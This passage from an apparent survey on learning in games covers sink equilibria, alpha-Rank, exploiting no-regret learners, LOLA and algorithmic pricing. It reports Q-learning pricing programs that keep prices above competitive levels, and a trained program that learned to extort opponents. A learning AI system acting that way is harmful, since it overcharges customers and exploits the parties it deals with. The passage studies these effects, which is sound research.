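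Larger games can produce chaotic paths, which are hard to classify. Papadimitriou and Piliouras turned to a theorem that the mathematician Charles Conley proved in the 1970s, which uses a looser notion of a cycle. Let $f(x)$ be the state that a learning rule reaches from $x$ in one step. An $\varepsilon$-chain is a sequence of states $x_0,x_1,\dots,x_n$ with

$$|x_{k+1}-f(x_k)|<\varepsilon ,$$

so after each step somebody may nudge the players by less than $\varepsilon$. A state is chain recurrent if, for every $\varepsilon$ above zero, some $\varepsilon$-chain leads from it back to itself. Papadimitriou and Piliouras imagine Alice simulating the players on a computer while Bob controls the rounding errors. A state is chain recurrent if Bob can always convince Alice that she is on a cycle, however precise her computer is. Two states belong to the same chain component if chains lead from each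 to the other for every $\varepsilon$.

Conley proved that every path approaches the chain recurrent states, and that some quantity falls along every path outside those states and stays constant within each chain component. Potential games have a similar measure of progress, so Papadimitriou and Piliouras conclude that every game is a potential game if chain components are the goal. This conclusion is of limited use because the quantity can be the same everywhere, as it is in matching pennies, where the whole strategy space is one component.

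If small random nudges keep disturbing the players, they eventually leave any component from which chains lead elsewhere and end up in a sink component, which no chain leaves. In the battle of the sexes, each of the five resting points is a component, and the two pure equilibria are the sinks. But a dynamical system can have infinitely many components and no sink, and nobody had a general way to compute the components of a game. Papadimitriou and Piliouras therefore looked for a simpler substitute for them.

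### The preference graph

A game's preference graph has a point for every combination of pure actions. An arrow runs from one point to another if they differ in a single player's action and that player gets a higher payoff at the second. Biggar and Shames (2025), in *Preference graphs*, trace the idea through decades of game theory, where it has appeared under half a dozen names.

In Shapley's version of rock-paper-scissors, a loss and a tie both pay 0, and recent papers draw arrows in both directions when payoffs are equal. A common variant avoids these two-way arrows by paying 2 for a win, 1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Its graph has nine points and 18 arrows. Four arrows lead out of each tie, because either player would gain by switching to either of the other throws, and no arrow leads into a tie. Each of the other six outcomes has one arrow out, along which the loser switches to the throw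 that would win. These six arrows form a ring, the same one that fictitious play follows. Every path from a tie enters this ring and stays in it.

A sink equilibrium is a group of outcomes, like this ring, that can all be reached from one another and that no arrow leaves. Every finite game has at least one. We can find one by starting with any outcome and grouping it with every outcome that it can reach and that can reach it. If an arrow leaves this group, we follow it and repeat. The arrows can't lead back to an earlier group, because the two would then have been one group, so the search must stop. A strict Nash equilibrium is a sink with a single outcome, because any player who moved away from it alone would do worse.

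A computer can find all the sinks in time proportional to the number of points and arrows, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard. This assumes the computer has the full payoff table, which grows exponentially with the number of players. For large games with a compact description, finding sinks can be extremely hard.

A Markov–Conley chain is a sink equilibrium with a probability on each arrow, such as equal probabilities for all arrows leaving a point. It describes a random walk that never leaves the sink. In Shapley's game, the walk spends a sixth of its time at each outcome on the ring. Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved that a version of multiplicative weights with added noise and occasional experiments almost surely ends up in a sink. They acknowledge that the result relies on rare events, so the players may take a very long time to reach one.

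A game can still have several sinks, but we can calculate which one the players will reach from a given starting point. In the battle of the sexes, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the row and column players go to the opera. Under the replicator dynamic, players who start with $p+q$ above 1 end up at the opera, and those who start below 1 end up at the football. Each region covers half of the square of possible starting points, so if all starting points are equally likely, the "meaning" of the game is an even chance of either venue.

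### Do sinks match the attractors?

Papadimitriou and Piliouras suggested that sinks could stand in for the attractors of the replicator dynamic. A sink is a set of pure outcomes, while an attractor is a region of mixed strategies, so the comparison uses the sink's content. This is the set of all mixed strategies under which only outcomes in the sink can occur. In Shapley's game, the content consists of the six edges of the ring. On each edge, one player mixes between two throws while the other always plays the same one.

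The stronger form of the conjecture was that the attractors are exactly the contents of the sinks. The weaker form was that each attractor contains exactly one sink and each sink lies in an attractor.

In 2023 Biggar and Shames proved part of this: every attractor contains at least one sink. The replicator dynamic preserves volume in suitable coordinates, so every attractor must include states in which some player never uses one of their actions. Removing that action leaves a smaller game with the same dynamic, so the argument repeats until it reaches a pure outcome. If an arrow leads away from that outcome, a player who gives the better action even a tiny probability will shift towards that action. The attractor must therefore contain every outcome that can be reached by following the arrows, including a sink. This was the first proof that the replicator dynamic has finitely many attractors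 in every game. Biggar and Shames also showed that a two-player zero-sum game has one sink, whose content is the only attractor.

*Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) then refuted both forms of the conjecture. The battle of the sexes shows how the stronger form fails. Suppose it is part of a larger game with a sink that includes both meetings and the outcome where each person goes alone to their own favourite venue, but not the outcome where each goes alone to the other's favourite. When each person is at their own favourite venue, either would gain by joining the other, so every arrow within this part of the game leads away from that outcome. Biggar and Papadimitriou call such a point a local source.

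If both people start to switch at the same rate, they stay on the line $p+q=1$ and approach the mixed equilibrium, where the excluded outcome occurs one time in nine. This path can start arbitrarily close to the local source, so an attractor that contains the source must also contain the path. The attractor is therefore larger than the content of the sink.

The weaker form fails in a game with three players. Its essential part works as if each player had a light switch, and all three earned 1 if an odd number of switches were on and 0 otherwise. When all the switches are off, anyone gains by turning one on, but after that nobody wants to move. No sequence of arrows leads from all off to all on. But suppose each player turns their switch on with the same probability $w$. The replicator dynamic is then

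$$\dot w=w(1-w)(1-2w)^2 .$$

The right side is never negative, so one path rises from near 0 to one half, and another from just above one half to 1. An attractor that contains "all off" must therefore contain the halfway point, and so also "all on". Biggar and Papadimitriou added actions that put these two outcomes in different sinks, so an attractor containing one sink must contain the other. They also built a two-player counterexample by linking several paths of this kind.

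### When the payoffs matter

The arrows record which deviations pay, but not how much. The amounts matter because they determine whether play near a sink moves towards it or away. Let $z(a)$ be the probability that the players choose the combination $a$ when they randomize independently. Under the replicator dynamic,

$$\dot z(a)=z(a)\sum_i\big[u_i(a_i,x_{-i})-u_i(x)\big].$$

A combination outside the sink therefore becomes less likely if the players' separate gains from moving towards it add up to less than zero.

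For two players, Biggar and Papadimitriou turned this into a simple test. It applies to every two-by-two part of the game that has three outcomes in the sink and one outside. At the corner diagonally opposite the outside outcome, the test sums what each player would gain by switching alone to their action in the outside outcome. If the sum is never positive, they call the sink pseudoconvex, and its content is an attractor. The battle of the sexes example fails because each person would gain 1 by leaving their favourite venue. Shapley's game passes. The corner opposite Rock–Rock is Paper–Scissors, where the row player would gain 1 by switching to Rock and the column player would lose 1, so the sum is zero.

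Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, extended the test to any number of players. Their condition, resilience to aggregate deviations, compares each outcome $b$ in a set with each outcome $a$ outside it:

$$\sum_i\big[u_i(a_i,b_{-i})-u_i(b)\big]\le 0 .$$

In games without exact ties, this condition guarantees that the set's content is an attractor of the replicator dynamic. In Shapley's game, the sums for the three ties are 0, −1 and −2 at every outcome on the ring. The condition isn't necessary, since some stable sets don't meet it.

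They also tested how much the preference graph determines for all follow-the-regularized-leader rules, including multiplicative weights. If a set of strategies is stable under any of these rules, no strictly profitable deviation leads from a pure outcome in the set to one outside. The converse holds when the set is formed by choosing some actions for each player and allowing every combination of them, but it can fail for other sets. In one of their games, three players have two actions each, and seven of the eight outcomes form the only smaller group that no arrow leaves. Yet when the first two players mix in a certain way, the third gains on average by switching to an action that gives the eighth outcome some probability. Learners who start near the strategies that produce only those seven outcomes can therefore drift away from them, even if they start by giving every action some probability.

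When a sink is a single cycle, however, the arrows are enough. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, proved that the content of such a sink is an attractor of the replicator dynamic, whatever the sizes of the payoffs and the number of players. They started with a continuous version of fictitious play. While the players stay at one outcome, the total that each action would have earned grows at a constant rate, so the totals at each switch are a linear function of the totals at the previous one. Multiplying the matrices for all the switches gives one matrix for a full circuit, and its eigenvalues show whether the cycle is stable. In Shapley's original game, the largest eigenvalue is almost ten, and each circuit takes that many times as long as the one before.

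The theorem also covers James Jordan's 1993 coin game, in which each of three players wants to mismatch the next. All heads and all tails are sources, and the other six outcomes form a ring. If a player gets 1 for a mismatch and loses 1 for a match, two players win and one loses at every outcome on the ring, so the average payoff there is 1/3, compared with 0 at the Nash equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou cite work by Kleinberg and colleagues showing that, in a family of games with this graph, payoffs on the ring can exceed those at equilibrium by an arbitrarily large factor.

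### Ranking programs

A developer with dozens of versions of a program may want to know which is best, but Elo ratings can't describe versions that beat each other in a cycle. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) bases its ranking on Markov–Conley chains. It treats each program as an action in a game whose payoffs are average results, as in PSRO's payoff table.

For each player in the game, the method imagines a population of $m$ individuals that all use the same program. Once in a while, one individual tries another program. The others may copy it, and are more likely to do so if it earns more. The newcomer either takes over or dies out before anyone tries something else. If it earns $\Delta$ more than the program in use, it takes over with probability

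$$\rho=\frac{1-e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1-e^{-m\alpha\Delta}},$$

or $1/m$ if the two earn the same. The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. In a population of 50, an equally good newcomer takes over 2% of the time. If $\alpha\Delta$ is 0.1 the chance is 9.6%, and if it is −0.1 the chance is 0.07%.

Each state of the Markov chain assigns one program to each population. At each step, the chain picks a possible change in one population at random and makes it with probability $\rho$. A state's score is the share of time the chain spends there in the long run. When $\alpha$ is very large, a change nearly always succeeds if it raises that population's payoff and nearly always fails if it lowers it, so the chain follows the arrows of the preference graph. As long as $\alpha$ is finite, the chain can occasionally leave a sink, so it has only one long-run distribution even if the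 game has several sinks. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising $\alpha$ until the ranking stops changing.

Suppose Rock beats Scissors by 1, Paper beats Rock by 0.5 and Scissors beats Paper by only 0.1. With one population of 50, the method gives:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 6% | 63% | 31% |
| α-Rank with α = 0.1 | 21% | 68% | 11% |
| α-Rank in the limit of large α | 33% | 33% | 33% |

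At $\alpha=0.1$, Paper does well because Scissors has only a small advantage over it and rarely takes over. With a large $\alpha$, even a small advantage is enough for Scissors to take over, and the three throws replace one another equally often.

Omidshafiei and colleagues applied the method to several sets of programs. Among seven versions of AlphaGo, the one with all the components received the entire score. An earlier analysis of the same versions had reached similar conclusions, but this case was easy because the results contained no cycles. Among 56 snapshots of AlphaZero from its chess training, the last ranked first with a score of 0.39, but one from about 86% of the way through training ranked fifth, ahead of several later ones. Among ten agents for a simulated soccer game, the method found many cycles and gave six agents a positive score. The top three were also the strongest in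 the study that supplied the data, but that study's top group did not include the other three.

### How much depends on the learning rule?

If a game's solution is defined as wherever learning leads, the same game could have different solutions under different learning rules. The recent theorems partly answer this objection. Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that a cycle is stable under the continuous version of fictitious play exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic. The restrictions that Abbadi and colleagues found apply to a whole family of rules.

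In matching pennies, the preference graph's arrows form a ring through all four outcomes, so the content of the sink is the entire strategy space. This fits the replicator dynamic, which circles. But magnetic mirror descent, the learning rule that the Stratego program Ataraxos builds on, settles at the mixed equilibrium, which the preference graph does not identify.

Even a small change in how players improve can affect whether they reach an equilibrium. Biggar and Shames give a zero-sum game in which the full preference graph has one sink, a pure equilibrium. The best-reply graph, which includes only the arrows that lead to a best reply, also has a cycle of four outcomes that no arrow leaves. Players who take turns making their best reply to the other's current action could stay on that cycle forever. If they sometimes tried other improvements, they would eventually find the equilibrium.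 Fictitious play also reaches it, because players respond to the opponent's whole history.

### Sinks that exclude almost nothing

In any two-player zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium, the sink contains every outcome, so it rules nothing out in rock-paper-scissors. It also doesn't describe how the players' strategies change over time. Yin, Chen and Sinopoli (2026), in *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies*, studied a single population that chooses among four strategies in a zero-sum game. If all four strategies always survive, every path that doesn't start at rest is a closed loop, and a small disturbance leaves the population close to that loop.

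A sink can include an action that no learner would keep using. In matching pennies, suppose the mismatcher has a third action, a copy of tails that pays 0.1 less, so that real tails strictly dominates it. A mismatcher who is showing heads and losing would still gain by switching to either kind of tails, so an arrow leads to the copy and the sink contains all six outcomes. Under the replicator dynamic, the odds of real tails against the copy grow as $e^{0.1t}$, so the copy disappears whenever the player starts with some probability on both. If real tails starts out a million times less likely than the copy, it takes about 138 units of time to catch up, and a more lopsided start would take longer. An attractor has to draw in all nearby starting points at some common minimum pace, so the only attractor here is the whole strategy space. Biggar and Papadimitriou suggest that a weaker notion of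 convergence would give sharper predictions in such cases.

Abbadi and colleagues use four games to show a related problem. The games differ in a single payoff and have the same preference graph. None has an attractor smaller than the whole strategy space, yet the learners approach different parts of that space in different games.

Sinks predict learning better in other games. In Shapley's game, the mixed Nash equilibrium produces a tie a third of the time, while the sink correctly excludes ties. Abbadi and colleagues also cite a result that if a typical game with many players and relatively few actions has a pure equilibrium, then almost certainly some sequence of profitable moves leads to one from every outcome. In games with this property and no exact ties in payoffs, the attractors of the replicator dynamic are exactly the strict Nash equilibria. This is consistent with the finding by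 Sanders, Farmer and Galla that learning seldom converges in complicated games, because their calculation was for games with many actions.

### Why would anyone stay?

At a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. This is true of a sink equilibrium only if it consists of a single outcome. On the ring in Shapley's game, one player can always gain by switching, so play keeps cycling. A player who could predict the next switch would do even better by switching first, and could win nearly every round.

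Papadimitriou and Piliouras anticipated this objection and replied that a player who departs from one learning rule is following another, and that ideally a theorem would be general enough to cover the new rule too. No such theorem exists yet. The results on attractors assume that every player follows a rule from a specified family, but a player who predicts the others' next moves might use a rule outside that family.

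Omidshafiei and colleagues make a narrower claim for α-Rank, which they call "descriptive rather than prescriptive". The scores show which programs survive when populations copy success, but they give a player no guarantee. In the uneven version of rock-paper-scissors, a player who used the final scores as a mixed strategy would play each action a third of the time. An opponent who always played Rock would then win an average of 1/6 per round, whereas the Nash equilibrium strategy loses nothing on average to any opponent.

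## What happens when a player anticipates how the others learn?

A learning rule is a strategy for the repeated game, because it fixes what the player will do after any history. An opponent who knows the rule can predict the learner's responses and choose moves that steer them. Low external regret is not enough protection against such an opponent, and the players' choice of learning rules becomes a game too.

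### The value of moving first

Take the game that Shoham, Powers and Grenager used to show that players can teach each other:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium the players choose Down and Left, and the row player earns 2. The row player can earn more by committing to a mixed strategy before the column player chooses. If the row player uses Up with probability $p$, the column player expects $1-p$ from Left and $2p$ from Right, so it prefers Right when $p$ is above one third. The row player then earns $3p+4(1-p)=4-p$. Playing Up just over a third of the time therefore earns almost 11/3, or about 3.67.

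This number is the row player's Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by committing first:

$$V=\max_{x}\;\max_{b\in BR(x)}u_1(x,b),$$

where $BR(x)$ is the set of the other player's best replies to $x$. It is never below what the leader earns in a Nash equilibrium, since the leader could commit to the equilibrium strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game it equals the value of the game.

Against a learner, the leader doesn't need to announce its strategy. If the row player uses Up in 35% of rounds, Right earns the column player 0.70 a round and Left 0.65, so a no-regret learner ends up playing Right in nearly every round. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a leader can get as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, under a mild condition on the learner's actions. *Playing against no-regret players*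 (2022) shows that this guarantee can fail with two learners, and proves a weaker one that assumes the learners reply with a correlated equilibrium.

### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

Against some learners, a leader who changes strategy partway through can do better still. Here is Deng and colleagues' example, with a small bonus in the top left corner set to 0.1:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
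|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader, who picks the row, wants the outcome (Bottom, Right). But Right is a best reply for the follower only if the leader plays Top at least half the time, and the leader then averages 0 or less. The leader also gets 0 if the follower plays Left and loses 2 if the follower plays Middle, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

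Suppose the leader plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner who always picks the action that would have earned the most so far. The table shows these running totals for each action.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | – |

The leader earns nothing for 550 rounds and then 2 a round for 450, an average of 0.9. Middle is the learner's best reply from round 501 on, but its losses from the first half keep its total behind until the game ends. Deng and colleagues proved that the trick works against every mean-based learner, meaning one that seldom plays an action whose total payoff is far below the best action's. Standard versions of multiplicative weights are mean-based.

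The learner has no external regret, since its total is 0 and no fixed action would have earned more. Its swap regret, which allows a separate replacement for each action, is 450, because Middle would have earned 1 in each round where the learner played Right. The leader therefore can't exploit a learner with low swap regret this way. More generally, if a learner has low swap regret, each action it plays often is nearly a best reply to the leader's average play in the rounds where the learner used that action, so the leader can't average much more than the Stackelberg value over those rounds.

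Low external regret is enough to prevent a leader from earning more than the Stackelberg value in zero-sum games. It is also enough when the learner has only two actions, because low external regret then implies low swap regret. In other games, the learner needs low swap regret for this guarantee. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any learner without it, there is some game in which a leader can earn more than the Stackelberg value.

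The protection can be slow to take effect. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a game with Stackelberg value 0 in which a mistake by the learner gives the leader a payoff of 1 but lowers the learner's own payoff by only a small amount $c$. If the learner's swap regret is $r$ per round, the leader can average up to $r/c$. When $c$ is 0.01, a regret of 0.005 is enough for the leader to average 0.5.

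Finding the best plan against a learner can also be hard. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method always comes within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan against a mean-based learner. This holds even if the leader knows the learner's rule exactly and may randomize. The result concerns the hardest games, though, and the two-phase plan above needed almost no computation. In zero-sum games, a leader who best-replies to the learner's current mixture falls short of the best plan by at most the bound on the learner's regret.

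A learner can also mislead the leader. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) constructs a player with low swap regret that acts as if its payoffs were different. This player punishes the leader for using the Stackelberg strategy until the leader abandons it.

### Choosing a learning rule

In some contract problems, both sides gain if the learner uses a rule that the other can manipulate, so being impossible to exploit is not always best for the learner. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) therefore compares rules across every payoff function the opponent might have, assuming the opponent plans the best response to the rule. One rule dominates another if it never earns noticeably less per round and earns more against at least one such opponent. A rule is Pareto-optimal if no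 other rule dominates it.

Their analysis represents each learning rule by a menu, the set of long-run frequencies of play that an opponent could bring about. In the example above, the leader chose a mix of 50% Top–Left, 5% Bottom–Left and 45% Bottom–Right. That mix isn't on the menu of a learner with low swap regret, because Right is a bad reply to Bottom. All rules with low swap regret have the same menu, so they are interchangeable for a patient opponent.

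Every rule with low swap regret is Pareto-optimal, whereas multiplicative weights and its relatives are dominated in some games. But infinitely many other rules are Pareto-optimal. A designer with a good guess about the opponent's payoffs can start from the low-swap-regret menu and add outcomes that would benefit the learner. In games with several moves, ordinary swap regret is not enough for these guarantees, but *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) proves similar ones for a stronger version.

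In that analysis, only one player commits to a rule. In 2002, Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a requirement that applies to every player. In their learning equilibrium, the players don't know at first which game from a given class they are playing, and no player can gain by switching to a different algorithm, whichever game it is. They also wanted any advantage from switching to disappear within a polynomial number of rounds.

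Such algorithms exist for repeated games in which the players see one another's actions and payoffs. The players first try every combination of actions to learn the payoff table, then play an equilibrium they can all compute from it. If a player deviates, the others switch to the strategies that most limit that player's payoff. When players see only their own payoffs, a learning equilibrium need not exist. Fudenberg and Levine's objection to the normative agenda also applies, since the idea doesn't explain how the players came to use matching algorithms. The others could mistake a newcomer with a different but equally sensible algorithm for a cheat and punish them.

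### What memory adds

Those punishments require players to remember what happened. The prisoner's dilemma shows how much difference that makes:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. Suppose instead that the players meet repeatedly and value each round at $\delta$ times the one before, and that each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Cooperating is worth $-1/(1-\delta)$ in total. Defecting earns 0 now and −2 in every later round, for a total of $-2\delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium whenever $\delta$ is at least one half.

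The folk theorem extends this by showing that, if the players are patient enough, almost any payoffs above what each could secure alone can arise in equilibrium. The one-shot Nash equilibrium is therefore the wrong standard for players with memory. Two players who keep cooperating may be in an equilibrium of the repeated game. They are in one if each player's whole strategy, including its response to moves that never happen, is a best reply to the other's.

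Memory doesn't add equilibria in every game. *Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2023) studies two-action zero-sum games, such as matching pennies, with players who remember one round. The only equilibrium is for players to ignore what they remember and play as they would without memory, but learners with memory move away from it.

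### Shaping how an opponent learns

Ordinary learners seldom find cooperation even when it is an equilibrium. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues had two policy-gradient learners with one-round memories play the repeated prisoner's dilemma above. The learners averaged about −1.98 a round, which means they defected almost constantly.

Their alternative, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), takes the other player's next update into account. Let $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ be player 1's long-run payoff. An ordinary learner improves it as if $\theta_2$ were fixed. A LOLA player assumes that the opponent is about to take a gradient step, and so improves

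$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\;\theta_2+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\big).$$

To a first approximation, this adds one important term to the usual gradient:

$$\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2\big)\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1 .$$

The vector on the right measures how changes in the opponent's strategy affect player 1. The matrix measures how player 1's strategy affects the direction in which the opponent learns. In the prisoner's dilemma, player 1 gains if the opponent cooperates more, and the opponent learns to cooperate more if player 1 cooperates in return. The extra term therefore pushes player 1 towards tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's last move. Two LOLA players usually ended up close to tit-for-tat, and their average reward of about −1.06 was close to the reward for full cooperation.

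LOLA assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when both players use it. Alistair Letcher and colleagues showed in 2019 that this false assumption can hurt both players. In one simple game, each LOLA player acts as if the other will give way, and the two settle on a worse outcome than ordinary learners would reach. A player that can shape how others learn also may not use that ability for cooperation. In 2022 Chris Lu and colleagues trained a program over many complete learning runs of its opponent, and the program learned to extort ordinary learners in the prisoner's dilemma.

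### Programs that set prices

Competing sellers face a similar dilemma, since each gains by undercutting the other but both lose if prices fall. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple programs would learn to keep prices high without communicating. In the main experiment, two programs, each with a unit cost of 1, chose from 15 prices in every round. Customers favoured the cheaper product but did not all switch to it.

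Each program used Q-learning and remembered the last pair of prices, so it could be in 15 × 15 = 225 situations. After charging price $a$ in situation $s$, earning profit $\pi$ and arriving in situation $s'$, it updated one entry of its table:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big].$$

At first, each program chose prices at random, then it increasingly chose the price with the highest entry for its current situation. A session ended when neither program's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

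The one-shot Nash price is about 1.47 and the price that maximizes joint profit is about 1.92. In sessions where both programs settled on one common price, the most frequent was 1.78, about two thirds of the way up. To measure the effect on profit, they used

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi^N$ the profit at the one-shot equilibrium and $\pi^M$ the profit under full collusion. The average was 85%. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

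The argument about memory implies that high prices could be an equilibrium of the repeated game. To find out what sustained them, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. When both programs had been charging 1.78, the rival responded by dropping to about 1.54, and prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The price war made the cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small cut, both programs then charged less than the cut price, which looks more like retaliation than like a disturbance dying away. Programs without memory can't punish a cut, and their prices stayed much closer to the one-shot level. So did the prices of programs that gave little weight to future profit.

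### Punishment or untested habit?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs, then stopped the learning to examine the strategies. They found the same price war after a forced price cut, but, like earlier critics, they also found it after a forced increase. A rule that punishes every departure from the plan would produce both results, so this alone doesn't rule out punishment. But in nine out of ten pairs, prices returned to the same level or cycle from all 225 situations, so they would have recovered from any disturbance.

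They also calculated each program's exact best reply to its partner. A single price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best plan, which anticipates how the partner will react, raised a program's discounted profit by an average of 17.5%. Both programs were already playing a best reply in only one pair. Calvano and colleagues had counted about half their sessions as equilibria and put the average loss from imperfect play at 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the disagreement mainly to which deviations each team checked. Incomplete training probably also explains some of it, because the gain fell to 10.4% in five pairs trained until their strategies stopped changing. The price war usually makes a single cut unprofitable, but it often leaves a better-planned deviation profitable, and the programs never tried one.

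The strategies also largely failed with unfamiliar partners. On a scale where 0 is the one-shot price and 1 is the joint-profit price, programs averaged 0.67 with their training partners and 0.13 with programs from other runs. The Hanabi programs' conventions failed similarly in cross-play.

Other critics trace the high prices to poor exploration. A Q-learning program updates only the entry for the price it just charged, so its estimate of what a lower price would earn may be badly out of date. Hartline reports simulations by Asker and colleagues in which memoryless programs kept prices high for this reason but competed normally when they updated the estimates for all prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which enough random exploration removed the effect and notes the lack of evidence that sellers commonly use Q-learning. *Learning to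 Charge More* (2025) proves that high prices can lock in once experimentation ends.

Speed is a further problem. With settings in the middle of the range Calvano and colleagues tested, the programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, or more than a year and a half at one price a minute. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that this is too slow to matter to a firm. They add that the firms would have to start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, which suggests an explicit agreement. Evidence from real markets is harder to dismiss. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both of two local rivals adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This result doesn't show how the software kept prices up.

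### High prices without threats

Prices can stay high even if no program punishes anyone. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds this for sellers that estimate demand and then choose the price that looks best. One known cause is that a program ignoring its competitors may underestimate how many customers a lower price would attract.

In that case somebody is making a mistake. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, showed that mistakes aren't necessary either. Suppose sellers A and B have no costs, and one customer buys from the cheaper of them at any price up to 1. Seller A uses a no-regret learner. Seller B ignores A completely and draws each price at random, so that the chance of a price of at least $p$ is

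$$\frac{1}{e\,p}\qquad\text{for } \tfrac1e\le p\le 1 .$$

B therefore charges exactly 1 about 37% of the time. If A charges just under $p$, it wins with probability $1/(ep)$ and earns about $p\times 1/(ep)=1/e$, or 0.37, whatever $p$ is. A tiny change in B's odds makes a price just under 1 the best reply, and A's learner finds it. A then sells at nearly 1 whenever B charges 1, and B makes all the other sales at its own lower prices. B's average profit is

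$$\int_{1/e}^{1}p\cdot\frac{1}{e\,p^2}\,dp=\frac1e ,$$

the same as A's. The customer pays an average of 0.74, where competition would have brought the price close to zero.

B is using its Stackelberg strategy. If A's learner has low swap regret, B can't do better with any other algorithm, and A can't do better than learn the best reply to B's fixed odds. The two algorithms are therefore in equilibrium, although neither contains a threat. Yet B has very high external regret, because while A charges almost 1, a fixed price just below A's would appear to earn B nearly 1 a round instead of 0.37. B could not earn that much for long, because A's learner would lower its price in response.

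Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also proved that two mean-based no-regret learners end up at the competitive price here, much as in Nisan and Zerah's market, so prices stay higher only if one seller does something other than learn. Hartline describes a proposal to regulate pricing programs on this basis. An auditor would estimate each seller's swap regret from its prices and sales, without seeing its code, and sellers like B would fail. But when the auditor doesn't know the sellers' costs, programs that charge too much can pass, because their prices look competitive for a firm with higher costs.

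## What is the target when strategies are neural networks?

The price-setting programs stored what they learned in tables, and most of the theory so far treats a strategy as a list of probabilities, one for each action. A program that plays Go or Stratego instead adjusts the weights of a neural network. A game between two networks may have no equilibrium in which each player uses a single network, so this changes what learning can aim for. Some weaker targets always exist but are hard to compute. Programs can reach others quickly, but these still allow some very poor play.

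### Why the existence proofs fail

A payoff is concave in a player's strategy if, halfway between any two strategies, the player earns at least the average of what those two earn. Daskalakis, in *Game Theory & Machine Learning*, cites theorems from 1952 and 1965 that guarantee an equilibrium in which each player uses a single strategy, provided each player's payoff is continuous and concave in that player's own strategy. Each player's strategies must also form a closed, bounded set that contains every point between any two of its members. Nash's theorem is a special case because the payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average, which is concave in the probabilities.

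A player's payoff is usually not concave in its network's weights. For example, suppose a network with a single weight $\theta$ shows heads with probability $e^\theta/(1+e^\theta)$ and plays the matcher in matching pennies against an opponent who always shows heads. It earns −0.96 at $\theta=-4$ and 0 at $\theta=0$, an average of −0.48. If its payoff were concave, it would earn at least that average at the midpoint, $\theta=-2$, but it earns −0.76 there.

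That example is harmless because the payoff still rises steadily with $\theta$, but larger networks cause more trouble. Swapping two of a network's internal units along with their connections doesn't change how it plays. But averaging the weights of the original and swapped versions makes the two units identical, and the result usually plays differently. The strategy halfway between two best replies can therefore be a bad one, while the existence proofs require every strategy between them to be a best reply too.

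A game can lack an equilibrium in single choices even when each player picks only one number. In one such game, one player picks $x$ between 0 and 1 to maximize $(x-y)^2$, and the other picks $y$ between 0 and 1 to minimize it. The $y$ player's only best reply is to copy $x$, which leaves the $x$ player with 0. The $x$ player can then earn at least 1/4 by moving to the farther end of the interval, so no pair of choices is an equilibrium. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) uses the same game with the roles reversed.

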